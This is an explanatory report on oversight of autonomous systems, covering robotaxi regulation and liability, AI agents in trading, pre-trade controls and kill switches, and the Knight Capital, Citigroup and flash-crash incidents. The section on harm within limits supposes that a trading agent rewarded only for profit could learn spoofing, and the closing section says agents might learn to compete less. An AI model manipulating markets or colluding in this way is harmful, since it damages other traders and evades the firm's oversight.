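|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require crash reports, investigate defects, order recalls and grant exemptions from vehicle standards | Does not approve driving software before launch |
| NTSB | Investigate accidents and recommend changes | Cannot order anyone to make them |
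| California DMV | Grant, restrict or suspend permits for testing and deployment | Has no power in other states |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Authorise passenger service and approve passenger safety plans | Does not decide where the cars may drive |
| California cities | Report problems and ask the company or the state to act | Cannot set their own permit rules for robotaxis |

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. Before that, it learned of many such crashes from the press or the police, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). In June 2025, NHTSA narrowed the requirement to focus on crashes that are more likely to need a review.

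When a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). The child had run out from behind a double-parked car and reported minor injuries. But the crash-reporting rule does not cover a car that passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything. This is one reason the school-bus investigation began with media reports. Regulators could close part of the gap by also requiring reports of serious traffic violations.

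If NHTSA finds a safety defect, it can order a recall, although most companies recall their vehicles before it does. The company proposes its own remedy, and the agency may not question it until there are signs of failure. In the school-bus case, almost a year passed between the completed update and the recall query. California imposed its ban within a week of the incidents in early November. The DMV could restrict the permit because of an immediate hazard, without first proving a defect in the software.

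In California, two agencies issue permits for driverless services. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) records that the DMV approved a much larger operating area for the company in November 2025. Waymo also needed the utilities commission to approve its updated passenger safety plan, which the commission did on 14 August 2026, according to CPUC's *Advice Letter Status Certificate* (2026). Other states have been less strict. Texas, for example, did not require a special state permit for driverless services when the violations in Austin began, and its law prevents cities from regulating them. In 2025, Texas passed a law that introduced state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles and allows the state to suspend that authorisation.

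NHTSA can also exercise control through exemptions, but only over vehicles that do not meet federal standards. These standards assume a human driver and require equipment such as a brake pedal. A special exemption covers research and demonstrations, and a general exemption allows commercial use. Zoox has a special exemption, so it cannot charge for rides. It applied for a general exemption in September 2025.

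Under a new approach, NHTSA can attach operating conditions to a general exemption and change them as the software develops or problems arise. That would work much like a state permit. But Waymo's Jaguar cars have ordinary controls and need no exemption, so the agency could not use these conditions to keep them off freeways.

Federal rules on the driving itself were still missing in mid-2026. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, reviewed the position at the end of June:

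- NHTSA had proposed four rule changes for vehicles without manual controls, which concern gear displays, windscreens, tyre labels and brakes. The brake proposal keeps the required stopping distances but does not cover whether the software brakes when it should.
- It had withdrawn AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme that the previous administration had proposed. Companies had indicated that few would join, and safety groups had objected that a voluntary programme was too weak.
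- It had not decided on Zoox's application.
- A committee of the House of Representatives had approved the BUILD America 250 Act, which would set safety requirements for driverless commercial vehicles such as trucks and allow a federal agency to override some state rules.
- The SELF DRIVE Act, which would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated vehicles, was still before Congress.

NHTSA also said in its July notice that it had begun work on performance requirements for driving systems. Carmakers would welcome a single set of national rules, which could require evidence before launch, as the recall system does not. National rules could also weaken the states' authority. If Congress overrode state permits for robotaxis before NHTSA had comparable powers, nobody could impose a quick ban like California's.

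### Rules and liability in other countries

In June 2026, the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations approved a global technical regulation for automated driving systems. The US, China, the EU, Japan, Canada and the UK all supported it. The regulation is meant to align performance requirements and assessment methods across countries, but it will not apply in the United States until NHTSA adopts it through its own rulemaking, which may take years.

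Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must get its vehicle authorised before launch and take responsibility for how it drives. A service with no driver on board also needs a licensed operator. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information or give false information to the authorities, so a company that acted as Cruise did could be prosecuted in Britain under a law written for such cases. Most of this system is not yet in operation. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring in the full system in the second half of 2027.

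In China, robotaxi companies depend heavily on permits from individual cities. In December 2023, the transport ministry issued national guidance calling for at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. That ratio gives staff far more capacity to handle a surge of requests than Waymo's ratio of roughly 43 vehicles per worker, but it removes much of the saving from driverless operation.

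Liability for a crash usually depends on whether the driver was careless, a question with no obvious answer when nobody was driving. Under a 2018 UK law, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. Shenzhen, a major Chinese test city, adopted a similar rule in 2022. When a driverless vehicle is at fault, its owner or manager pays first and can then claim against the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. In both systems, injured people can be compensated without first finding out which part of the software failed.

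The United States has no equivalent federal rule, so victims generally sue under state law for negligence or a defective product. Robotaxis make this easier in one respect, because a company such as Waymo develops the driving system, owns the cars and runs the service, so fewer parties can blame one another. But responsibility can still be hard to assign. In June 2025 a cyclist sued Waymo over a crash in San Francisco, as Baron reports. She claimed that the car had stopped in a no-stopping zone beside a bike lane, and that a passenger then opened a door into her path despite a system meant to prevent this. A court in such a case may have to divide responsibility between Waymo, for where the car stopped, and the passenger, for opening the door.

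## Which trading decisions are already made without a human, and what do AI agents change?

Trading firms handed decisions to software long before robotaxis carried passengers. Computers send a large share of the orders on major exchanges without a person approving each one. Banks and funds widely use AI agents for research, but in 2026 few let an agent decide what to buy or sell. Some private investors already let agents make those decisions.

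### The stages of a trade

Suppose research by a fund's analysts shows that chipmakers' shares tend to rise after customers announce new data centres. The fund then chooses a position, such as buying shares in one chipmaker, and a size, such as 200,000 shares. Execution turns that decision into orders on an exchange. Risk monitoring compares the fund's possible losses with its limits while the fund holds the shares.

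| Stage | What software does at institutional firms | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Searches data, writes code and tests ideas, increasingly through AI agents | Which ideas to pursue and which results to believe |
| Choice of position | Picks trades at market makers and systematic funds, makes suggestions elsewhere | Individual trades at discretionary funds, the choice of model elsewhere |
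| Sizing | Calculates amounts from a formula | How much capital a strategy gets |
| Execution | Splits, times and sends orders | The instruction and its limits, such as a maximum price |
| Risk monitoring | Measures exposure and blocks some orders | The limits, and what to do when losses approach them |

Trade execution has been largely automatic for about two decades. In India, algorithms accounted for 50% of cash-market turnover on the National Stock Exchange in the 2025 financial year, up from 17% in 2011, according to Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research*, a promotional article that cites exchange data. Such figures include any order an algorithm sends, whether a person or a program chose the trade.

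Firms differ in how much they automate the choice and size of a position. At a discretionary fund, a portfolio manager picks the shares. At a systematic fund, a statistical model may rank thousands of shares and calculate how much of each to hold, while staff decide which models to run and can override them. High-frequency market makers automate the most. Their software chooses, sizes and sends every order within limits that staff set beforehand.

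AI agents have so far changed research the most. Man Group, a large investment manager, has described a system called AlphaGPT in which one agent proposes ideas, a second writes code to test them on the firm's data, and a third checks the results for statistical significance, risk and economic sense. The firm says the system produced dozens of viable concepts in minutes. Balyasny, a hedge fund company, says one of its agents cut an economic scenario analysis from two days to about 30 minutes. These figures come from the companies themselves and do not show whether the resulting trades made money.

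Faster research also produces more false discoveries. If an agent tests 100 worthless strategies and keeps those with results so good that luck would produce them less than 5% of the time, about five will pass. Reviewers then need a stricter threshold or fresh data to remove them. Don Cody, founder of Global Macro Asset Management, says in The Daily Upside's *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager* that AI can create a hundred strategies in a day but cannot identify the one that will survive conditions nobody has seen yet.

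Much of how fund managers choose positions seems routine enough for a machine to copy, but the profitable part may be harder to automate. Lauren Cohen of Harvard Business School and his colleagues trained an AI system on the decisions of thousands of US equity fund managers, according to a column in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. The system correctly predicted 71% of the managers' later trades, but the managers earned most of their returns from the other 29%.

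### Rules, trained traders and language models

A company announces that its chief executive is leaving, and its shares fall by 6%. Three kinds of trading system could respond very differently.

A rule-based algorithm programmed to sell after a 5% fall will do so. The same input produces the same order, so testers can replay past prices and trace each order to a rule. They can still miss a programming error or an unusual combination of conditions, but they can usually find the cause of a failure afterwards.

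A reinforcement-learning trader learns by trial and error, usually in a simulated market. Its designers choose what information it receives, which actions it can take and what earns a reward. Training then looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total reward. A simple reward for each step could be:

reward = change in portfolio value − trading costs − λ × risk

The designers use λ to set how heavily risk counts. Nobody writes a rule for a 6% fall, so the system may sell, wait or buy more, depending on what was rewarded in training. Designers can freeze the trained system and replay the same day with the same result, but they cannot tell from its learned numbers how it would act in a situation they have not tried. If the simulator understates how far a large order moves the price, the system may also learn to place orders that are too large for a real market.

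A language-model agent can read the announcement itself. It might conclude that the chief executive was the company's main problem and buy the shares. Its designers steer it with written instructions and decide which tools it can use. It is attractive because it can respond to events that have no close match in past prices.

That flexibility makes testing harder. An agent may give different answers to the same prompt, and no test set can cover every news article or social media post it might read. Testing on past data is also less reliable. If a model was trained on text from 2025, that text may include which shares rose in 2024, so a good result on 2024 data may reflect memorization rather than an ability to predict. Outside suppliers can also change a model at short notice, and test results from the old version may not hold for the new one.

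The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that industry members of the consultative group disagreed about how new these problems are. Some asked whether AI raises any risk that algorithmic trading did not already raise. Others pointed out that traditional algorithms are deterministic and AI systems may not be. A risk manager approving a rule-based algorithm knows how it will respond to given inputs, but one approving an agent has to rely more on limits to what it can do.

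Firms can avoid part of the problem by keeping the language model out of live trading. An agent can write a rule-based algorithm for programmers to check. If only the checked code then runs, the agent's variability ends before trading starts, but it remains if the agent makes a new judgement for every trade.

### How far financial firms had gone by late 2026

The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little evidence that firms used advanced AI in core trading and investment, or that they had adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk. One main reason for this limited use was that firms thought the risks of such unpredictable systems exceeded the gains. The committee, which monitors risks to the UK financial system, warned that the risks from advanced AI could grow rapidly as the technology improved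 and firms reassessed the gains.

In November, the Bank of England still considered the use of agentic AI in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), but it called for safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. Its wider report that month highlighted other AI risks, including heavy borrowing by AI companies and cyber attacks, as Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

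The best numbers come from a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial conduct regulator, published on 26 October. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI. The questions about agents went to a smaller group of 105 firms, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). In that group:

- 80% had agents that support decisions under human control.
- 46% had agents that can act within defined restrictions.
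- 22% had agents with conditional autonomy.
- 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy.

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a firm can use several kinds of agent. Fewer than 10% expected agents to make high-impact decisions such as executing trades or initiating payments, even counting planned uses, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The results are self-reported and cover only the firms that took part, so they cannot give a rate for the whole industry.

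Other surveys report much more autonomy. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That would be about 58% of all the firms surveyed, compared with 2% in the UK survey's top category. The two figures could both be right if the Alliance counted any action without approval as autonomy, because filing documents would then count as much as buying shares. In Hong Kong, a regulator's survey found that six of 20 large institutions used agentic AI in mid-2026 and five were piloting it, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*. Their uses included some trading-related work, but also document retrieval and software development.

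JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times report relayed in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). By contrast, Ai Funds launched a US share fund in summer 2026 and says its in-house agent makes the investment decisions. Its chief executive says that in most "AI-powered" investing, the AI suggests and a person decides.

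Many professional traders expect that division to last. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that they cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Relationships matter most for large or rarely traded securities, where finding a buyer can mean calling around. Some of the traders' bosses are less patient. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, a trade press report from June 2026, one raises the possibility of replacing ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager, which would still leave a person to supervise the agents. The report names hedging and bond markets among the likely areas. Neither group is a neutral forecaster, since traders want to protect their jobs and managers want to cut costs.

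### What trading contests can prove

Public contests have let language models trade without a person choosing each position. In each of four Alpha Arena contests, the start-up Nof1 gave eight leading models $10,000 each to trade US technology shares for two weeks. The contests tested trading on varied signals, defensive trading, awareness of rivals' results and the use of high leverage, meaning large positions relative to the money invested. Overall, the models lost about a third of their capital, according to Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. Only six of the 32 results showed a profit.

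The models behaved very differently under identical instructions. Grok 4.20, which had the best result, made 158 trades in that contest, while Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418. If each trade cost $1 in fees and price differences, Qwen would have spent 14% of its starting capital on trading and Grok less than 2%.

Two weeks is far too short to measure skill. Suppose a model can beat the market by 5% a year on average, which would be excellent, and its results relative to the market vary with a standard deviation of 20% a year. Over two weeks its expected advantage is about 0.2%, while the standard deviation is about 3.9%. It would have only a 52% chance of finishing ahead of the market. Showing its skill with 95% confidence would take:

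(1.96 × 20 ÷ 5)² ≈ 61 years

Picking out the best model after a contest makes luck look like skill. If eight models each had an independent 50% chance of making a profit, at least one would do so in more than 99% of contests. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 trading arenas and, unsurprisingly, found a profitable model in every one. A more informative result is that the median model made money in only two arenas.

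The losses in Alpha Arena are stronger evidence than the wins, since 26 losses in 32 would be very unlikely if each result were an independent coin toss. However, the models traded similar shares over the same weeks, so one market move could hurt several of them. Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, argues that language models need sophisticated supporting software and data before they can hope to make money. The contests may therefore understate what a well-equipped firm could achieve, and newer models may do better.

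A better test would run each model many times with the same instructions, over periods after its training data ends, and compare the results with an index fund after costs. Simulated markets make it easier to repeat tests, though they may not react as real ones do. The Bank of England is using simulated markets to study AI agents as portfolio managers in Project Logos, a collaboration with the Bank for International Settlements (an organisation of central banks).

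### Private investors and prediction markets

Private investors can have an agent trade for them without a risk committee's approval, and brokers have begun to offer them this service directly. Moomoo, a trading platform, introduced agentic trading in April 2026, and its US chief executive estimates that agents could execute some 20% of its volume by the end of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*. Moomoo sells the service, and no independent figure supports the forecast yet.

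The same article describes Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor whose agent looks for large, aggressive options trades and copies those it scores highly. He says his account grew from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months and that one trade returned more than 500%. Such stories are a poor guide to typical results because people who lose money are less likely to tell reporters.

The FCA found that four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 had used AI to help with investing, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The figure includes people who only asked a chatbot a question, so it is weak evidence of how many let an agent place orders.

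Building a trading system has also become much easier. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a hydrologist who had never traded describes using an AI coding agent to build a system for prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. A language model reads the news and estimates the probability of each event, and the system trades around the clock without supervision.

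It decides how much to stake with the Kelly criterion, a formula that aims for the fastest long-run growth. For a contract that costs p dollars and pays $1 if the event happens, with an estimated probability q above p, the share of capital to stake is:

(q − p) ÷ (1 − p)

If a contract costs 40 cents and the model estimates a 50% chance, the formula stakes about 17% of the capital. At an estimate of 70%, it stakes half. The formula is a fixed rule that anyone can check, but its input is a language model's judgement. If the model estimates 70% and the true chance is 40%, half the capital is at risk on a bet with no expected profit at any size. A cap on each stake would limit the damage without requiring anyone to judge the forecast. The commentary shows how easy such a system is to build, but it gives no trading results, so it doesn't show whether the system makes money.

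It also repeats claims that bots hold 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts on Polymarket, a crypto-based prediction market, and that AI agents operate more than 30% of its wallets. Both figures are second-hand and unverified. One person can open many wallets, and a bot may follow fixed rules without a language model.

The hydrologist argues that regulators are watching the wrong group, and he is right that their surveys cover regulated firms and not the individuals who build agents at home. Orders that go through a regulated broker still face the broker's checks, but a broker may struggle to tell a customer from an agent running on that customer's laptop. Some financial institutions have restricted automated access to accounts by outside software. The Financial Policy Committee considers it unresolved who should be accountable, and who should compensate the customer, when an agent's transaction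 goes wrong.

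## What stops a trading system that goes wrong?

Several defences guard against a trading program going wrong. The firm tests the program before release, automatic checks screen each order, and staff monitor the trading and can shut the program down. If these fail, the exchange can pause trading. The defences mostly respond to the price, size and number of orders, whatever produced them, so they apply to an AI agent as much as to a program that follows fixed rules.

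| Defence | Who operates it | Threshold or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Trading firm | EU: yearly stress test at twice the busiest level of the past six months |
| Pre-trade controls | Trading firm or its broker | Limits on price, size and exposure, at figures the firm or broker chooses |
| Real-time monitoring | The trader and separate risk staff | EU: alerts within five seconds |
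| Kill switch | Trading firm | EU: must cancel open orders immediately |
| Price bands | Exchange | US: usually 5% either side of the recent average price for large companies' shares |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | All US stock exchanges together | Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 share index |

Two sets of rules govern the firm's own defences. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. The EU's counterpart is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. The UK kept the text of RTS 6 after leaving the EU.

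### From testing to the kill switch

Under RTS 6, a firm must test a trading algorithm away from its live systems, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its release. Before the release, the firm must set limits on the number of securities and trading venues, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of positions. Anyone who changes the software must record what they changed, when, and who approved it.

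These duties are harder to meet when an outside supplier can change the model behind an AI agent, but RTS 6 still holds the firm fully responsible for software it buys. A firm can reduce this problem by insisting on a fixed model version. The testing rules exempt algorithms that only make investment decisions, as long as people execute the resulting orders manually. An agent could therefore escape these tests even if a trader always accepts its suggestions.

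Once the program is live, pre-trade controls automatically check its orders and can block them before they reach the market. RTS 6 requires limits on an order's price, value and number of shares, and on the number of messages a firm sends. Suppose an agent tries to buy 10,000 shares at €20, but an error adds a zero to the quantity. A maximum order value of €500,000 would block the resulting €2 million order. If the agent instead sent the correct €200,000 order 100 times, each order would pass that check, so RTS 6 also requires a limit on repeated executions. With a limit of 20, the system would switch itself off after buying €4 million of shares, and a designated member of staff would have to turn it back on.

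RTS 6 and the US rule both let firms set their own limits. The US rule requires controls against orders with the wrong price or size, duplicate orders, and orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold. The broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. This flexibility makes sense, because a normal order for a large bank could ruin a small firm, but it also means a firm can set its limits too high to be useful.

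Monitoring can catch problems that the checks miss. Under RTS 6, the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function must both monitor it in real time. Alerts about unexpected trading must appear within five seconds of the event. Regulators and trading venues must be able to reach the people monitoring it at all times.

Those people need a kill switch, a function that cancels a system's open orders or stops it from acting. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their open orders immediately, on every venue. Compliance staff must have direct access to the switch or constant contact with someone who does. The regulation sets a deadline for the alert but not for using the switch. It also requires a plan for shutting a system down without disrupting the market and for managing the positions that remain.

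### When the exchange steps in

A firm's controls mainly protect the firm, but an exchange can also protect everyone who trades there. US exchanges set a price band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, and trades cannot take place outside it. For most large companies, the band extends 5% above and below that average for most of the day. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

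A market-wide circuit breaker pauses trading in all US shares. Except late in the day, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% breaker triggered four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic. European exchanges set their own thresholds for pausing individual securities.

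These pauses work even if no one has found the faulty program, but they begin only after prices have moved a long way. A firm could lose hundreds of millions of dollars across many shares without pushing the whole market down by 7%.

### Knight Capital's old code

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its software flooded the market with unwanted orders for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) details the cause. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

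The fault was in a router, a program that takes a large order and sends smaller ones to exchanges until it has filled the large one. The router still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter in that function had once stopped it when the order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the function.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on the old function. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code, and nobody checked the work. When customers' orders reached that server, the setting switched on the old function, which kept sending orders with no counter to stop it. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer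 orders.

Most of Knight's pre-trade controls checked orders before they entered the router, and none compared the orders leaving the router with those going in. A price limit inside the router did not cover orders that had arrived before the market opened, including the 212 orders. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders.

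Monitoring also failed. Before trading began, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw the positions growing on a risk screen. The screen raised no alarms, did not display the limits, and lagged behind the market when trading was heavy.

The firm also had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system. Technicians searched for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too.

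The SEC concluded that a second check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send faulty orders. The firm paid a $12 million penalty in the first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, which had already given other brokers a strong reason to check their own controls.

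### What a faster response would have saved

Knight lost an average of about $10.2 million a minute (460 ÷ 45). It also built up unwanted positions worth $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold short. At a constant rate, an earlier stop would have had these results:

| Time until the system stops | Loss | Unwanted positions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $0.85 million | $12 million |
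| 1 minute | $10.2 million | $148 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | $6.65 billion |

The real losses did not grow this evenly, and they also depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares, but the scale of the difference is still informative. An alert after five seconds does not stop the trading by itself, because someone has to act on it. If that person takes a minute to understand the alert and press the kill switch, the loss comes to about $11 million, which a firm of Knight's size could have survived easily.

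An automatic limit would have been much faster. Unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. If Knight had connected that limit to the router, the system could have stopped the orders before anyone noticed a problem. But a low limit can also interrupt legitimate trading, and a firm that has many false stops may be tempted to raise the limit.

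### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed the value into the field for the number of units. This created a basket worth $444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended size, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

Citigroup's order system had hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and soft blocks, which were warnings a trader could dismiss. It displayed 711 messages in one pop-up window, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, reports that 65 of the messages were hard blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without noticing the mistake. People readily dismiss warnings when they see many of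 them, so such a long list offered little protection.

The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the basket, but Citigroup had set the main limit for a single stock at $2 billion. The erroneous basket contained 349 stocks, with an average order of about $1.3 billion, so a typical order was under the limit. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million. A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped the whole order, but the London desk didn't have one, although the bank's New York desk had had one since 2013.

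Further checks in the trading algorithm blocked $7 billion and then suspended orders worth $163 billion during trading. It also helped that the algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day. Even so, it sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes, about 24 times the amount the trader had meant to sell. An index of shares in continental Europe was down just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes. The FCA says the fall coincided with the trades, but does not attribute all of it to them.

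Monitoring again failed to stop the orders. The team that normally watched the desk's algorithms was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts. A separate risk team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The risk team emailed the covering team about 20 minutes after the trader had spotted the error and cancelled the remaining orders. It got no reply and waited four hours before following up.

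The London business lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it another £33.9 million, partly because the PRA had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls. The PRA also criticised the firm for testing each system separately. A test that followed an oversized order from the entry screen to the exchange could have revealed gaps between the systems.

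Citigroup's defences kept more than 99% of the erroneous basket out of the market, but the rest still caused serious harm. The case also shows that human control can fail. A person made and approved the error, and the monitoring staff did not respond, although a person also ended the incident. The most reliable protection against this kind of mistake would have been a limit that the trader could not override.

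### The flash crash and a five-second pause

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, jointly investigated the flash crash of 6 May 2010 and published their findings that September. The crash did not start with a software fault or a typing error.

Markets were already nervous that day when a large investor began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly passed them among themselves. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier one of the same size had taken the investor more than five hours.

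At 2:45 pm the futures exchange's automatic system detected that the next trades could push the price down too far, and it paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause. The price stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

The timing strongly suggests that the exchange's pause helped, although a single event is not enough to prove that prices would have kept falling without it. The investor's algorithm lacked a basic control. A minimum price, or a rule to slow down as the price fell, could have broken the loop in which selling raised trading volume and higher volume triggered more selling.

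The pause also covered only one market. Many shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover, and some sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from earlier levels. The fall was too small to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker of the time. In response, US exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares within weeks, and replaced them with today's price bands from 2013. Some people have since proposed market-wide stops designed for AI agents.

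### Harm within the limits

Limits are good at catching errors like those at Knight and Citigroup, where the orders were far larger or more numerous than anyone intended. A trading agent can also do harm without exceeding any limit.

In the simplest case, an agent loses money too slowly to trigger its controls. An agent with a daily loss limit of €50,000 could lose €40,000 every day without being stopped, and after 100 trading days the firm would have lost €4 million. A limit on total losses would catch this, as would a person who regularly reviews the agent's results.

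Manipulation is harder to catch because each order can have an ordinary size and a plausible price. Suppose an agent places ten sell orders of €40,000 each, slightly above the current price. Other traders see heavy selling and lower their prices. The agent buys at the lower price, then cancels its sell orders. This tactic, called spoofing, is illegal in the US and the EU. An agent that learns by trial and error could discover it if its reward depends only on profit, even if nobody asked for it. US law defines spoofing by the trader's intent to cancel the orders, and it is unclear whose intent counts when an agent finds the tactic by itself.

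RTS 6 requires firms to run automated surveillance for manipulation, but it allows alerts to arrive at the start of the next trading day, or at the end of that day if the process involves manual work. That is quick enough for an investigation, but an agent could repeat a manipulative tactic hundreds of times before anyone sees the first alert. Faster alerts would probably also be false more often, since honest traders cancel orders all the time too.

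Supervisors have so far mostly relied on existing rules. In January 2026 a UK parliamentary committee reported on whether regulators were doing enough about AI in finance, and called the Bank of England's approach "wait and see". Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal blog, summarised the official replies from April. The Treasury said existing rules already require firms to manage the risks of AI. The Bank rejected the committee's description, pointed to its 2023 principles for managing the risks of models, and said it intends to build on them in 2026. It has also made AI a supervisory priority for the year, and its Financial Policy Committee has asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

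The Treasury's argument is sound for the mistakes that RTS 6 was written to prevent. An order for $444 billion is as dangerous from a language model as from a tired trader. The argument is less convincing for agents that find harmful strategies within the limits, because neither RTS 6 nor the US rule requires a firm to explain why an algorithm chose a particular trade.

### Who answers for an agent outside a firm?

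Regulators know which firm to fine if a bank's agent causes damage, but it is less clear who should be held responsible for an agent that a private investor runs at home. A broker's checks still apply to that agent's orders, and under RTS 6 only the broker may set or change the limits for clients who trade directly under its trading code. But an agent with accounts at three brokers could spread its orders among them, and each broker could see and stop only the orders it received.

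Some software, such as self-custodial wallets, lets people hold and trade crypto assets without using a broker or handing the assets to a company. US rules require many firms that handle customers' derivatives orders to register, but it is unclear when this applies to developers who never hold customers' money. In March 2026 CFTC chairman Michael Selig told his staff to provide guidance on this, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig Unveils the Agency’s Comprehensive Regulatory Agenda* (2026). By May the agency was preparing formal rules on when such developers must register as brokers or as people associated with them, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Chair Michael Selig Signals Push for Formal Regulations Clarifying Broker Registration* (2026).

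Registering developers would let the regulator inspect them before anything goes wrong. However, a developer who publishes free software may not know who uses it or what they tell it to trade. Covering every such developer would be hard to enforce and could discourage useful tools. A narrower rule might cover only developers who choose the trades or earn fees from them.

The CFTC's Selig has promised a "grounded" approach to agentic finance and asked the industry for comments, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. The CFTC (2026) also announced a series of public forums on new financial technology. The agenda for the first, on 28 October, included the question of which CFTC requirements might apply when an agent trades on someone's behalf, but contained no decision, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at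 Oct. 28 Forum* (2026).

Registration would not settle who pays for a loss. Suppose an investor tells an agent to trade cautiously, but the agent stakes the whole account on one contract. The investor chose the agent and gave it access to the money, the developer designed how it interprets instructions, and the broker accepted the order. Making the investor pay would encourage investors to set strict limits, but few could judge the software beforehand. The developer is better able to prevent the fault, though it may have no control over the user's instructions or choice of model version. The broker can cap the loss, but it cannot know that the investor asked for caution.

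## Can AI trading agents destabilise a market when each firm supervises its own?

A firm's controls compare its own agent's orders with the firm's limits, so they cannot show that agents at 50 other firms are about to sell the same shares. Economists and central bankers worry that agents could harm a market even when every firm's controls work, either by selling together or by learning to compete less. The evidence comes mainly from theory and simulations, because few firms yet let agents choose trades.

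### How herding deepens a fall

Herding means that many traders buy or sell together, because they copy one another or react alike to the same news. Suppose 20 funds use agents built on the same language model, and a chipmaker announces that a customer has delayed an order. Every agent interprets this as a sign of weak demand and sells €5 million of shares. Each fund allows orders of up to €10 million, so no control blocks the sales. But the market receives €100 million of sell orders within a minute, and the price drops. Some agents then sell more because they treat the drop as further bad news, and others because they have reached the loss at which they were instructed to sell.

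A simple formula shows how far this can go. If a 1% fall triggers enough selling to push the price down by another k%, then:

total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − k)

A first fall of 1% grows to about 1.7% at k = 0.4 and to 5% at k = 0.8. Doubling the money that similar agents control could therefore triple the total fall, so a market might seem stable for years as adoption grows and then quickly become fragile. If k reaches 1, selling continues until the agents have nothing left to sell or others start buying.

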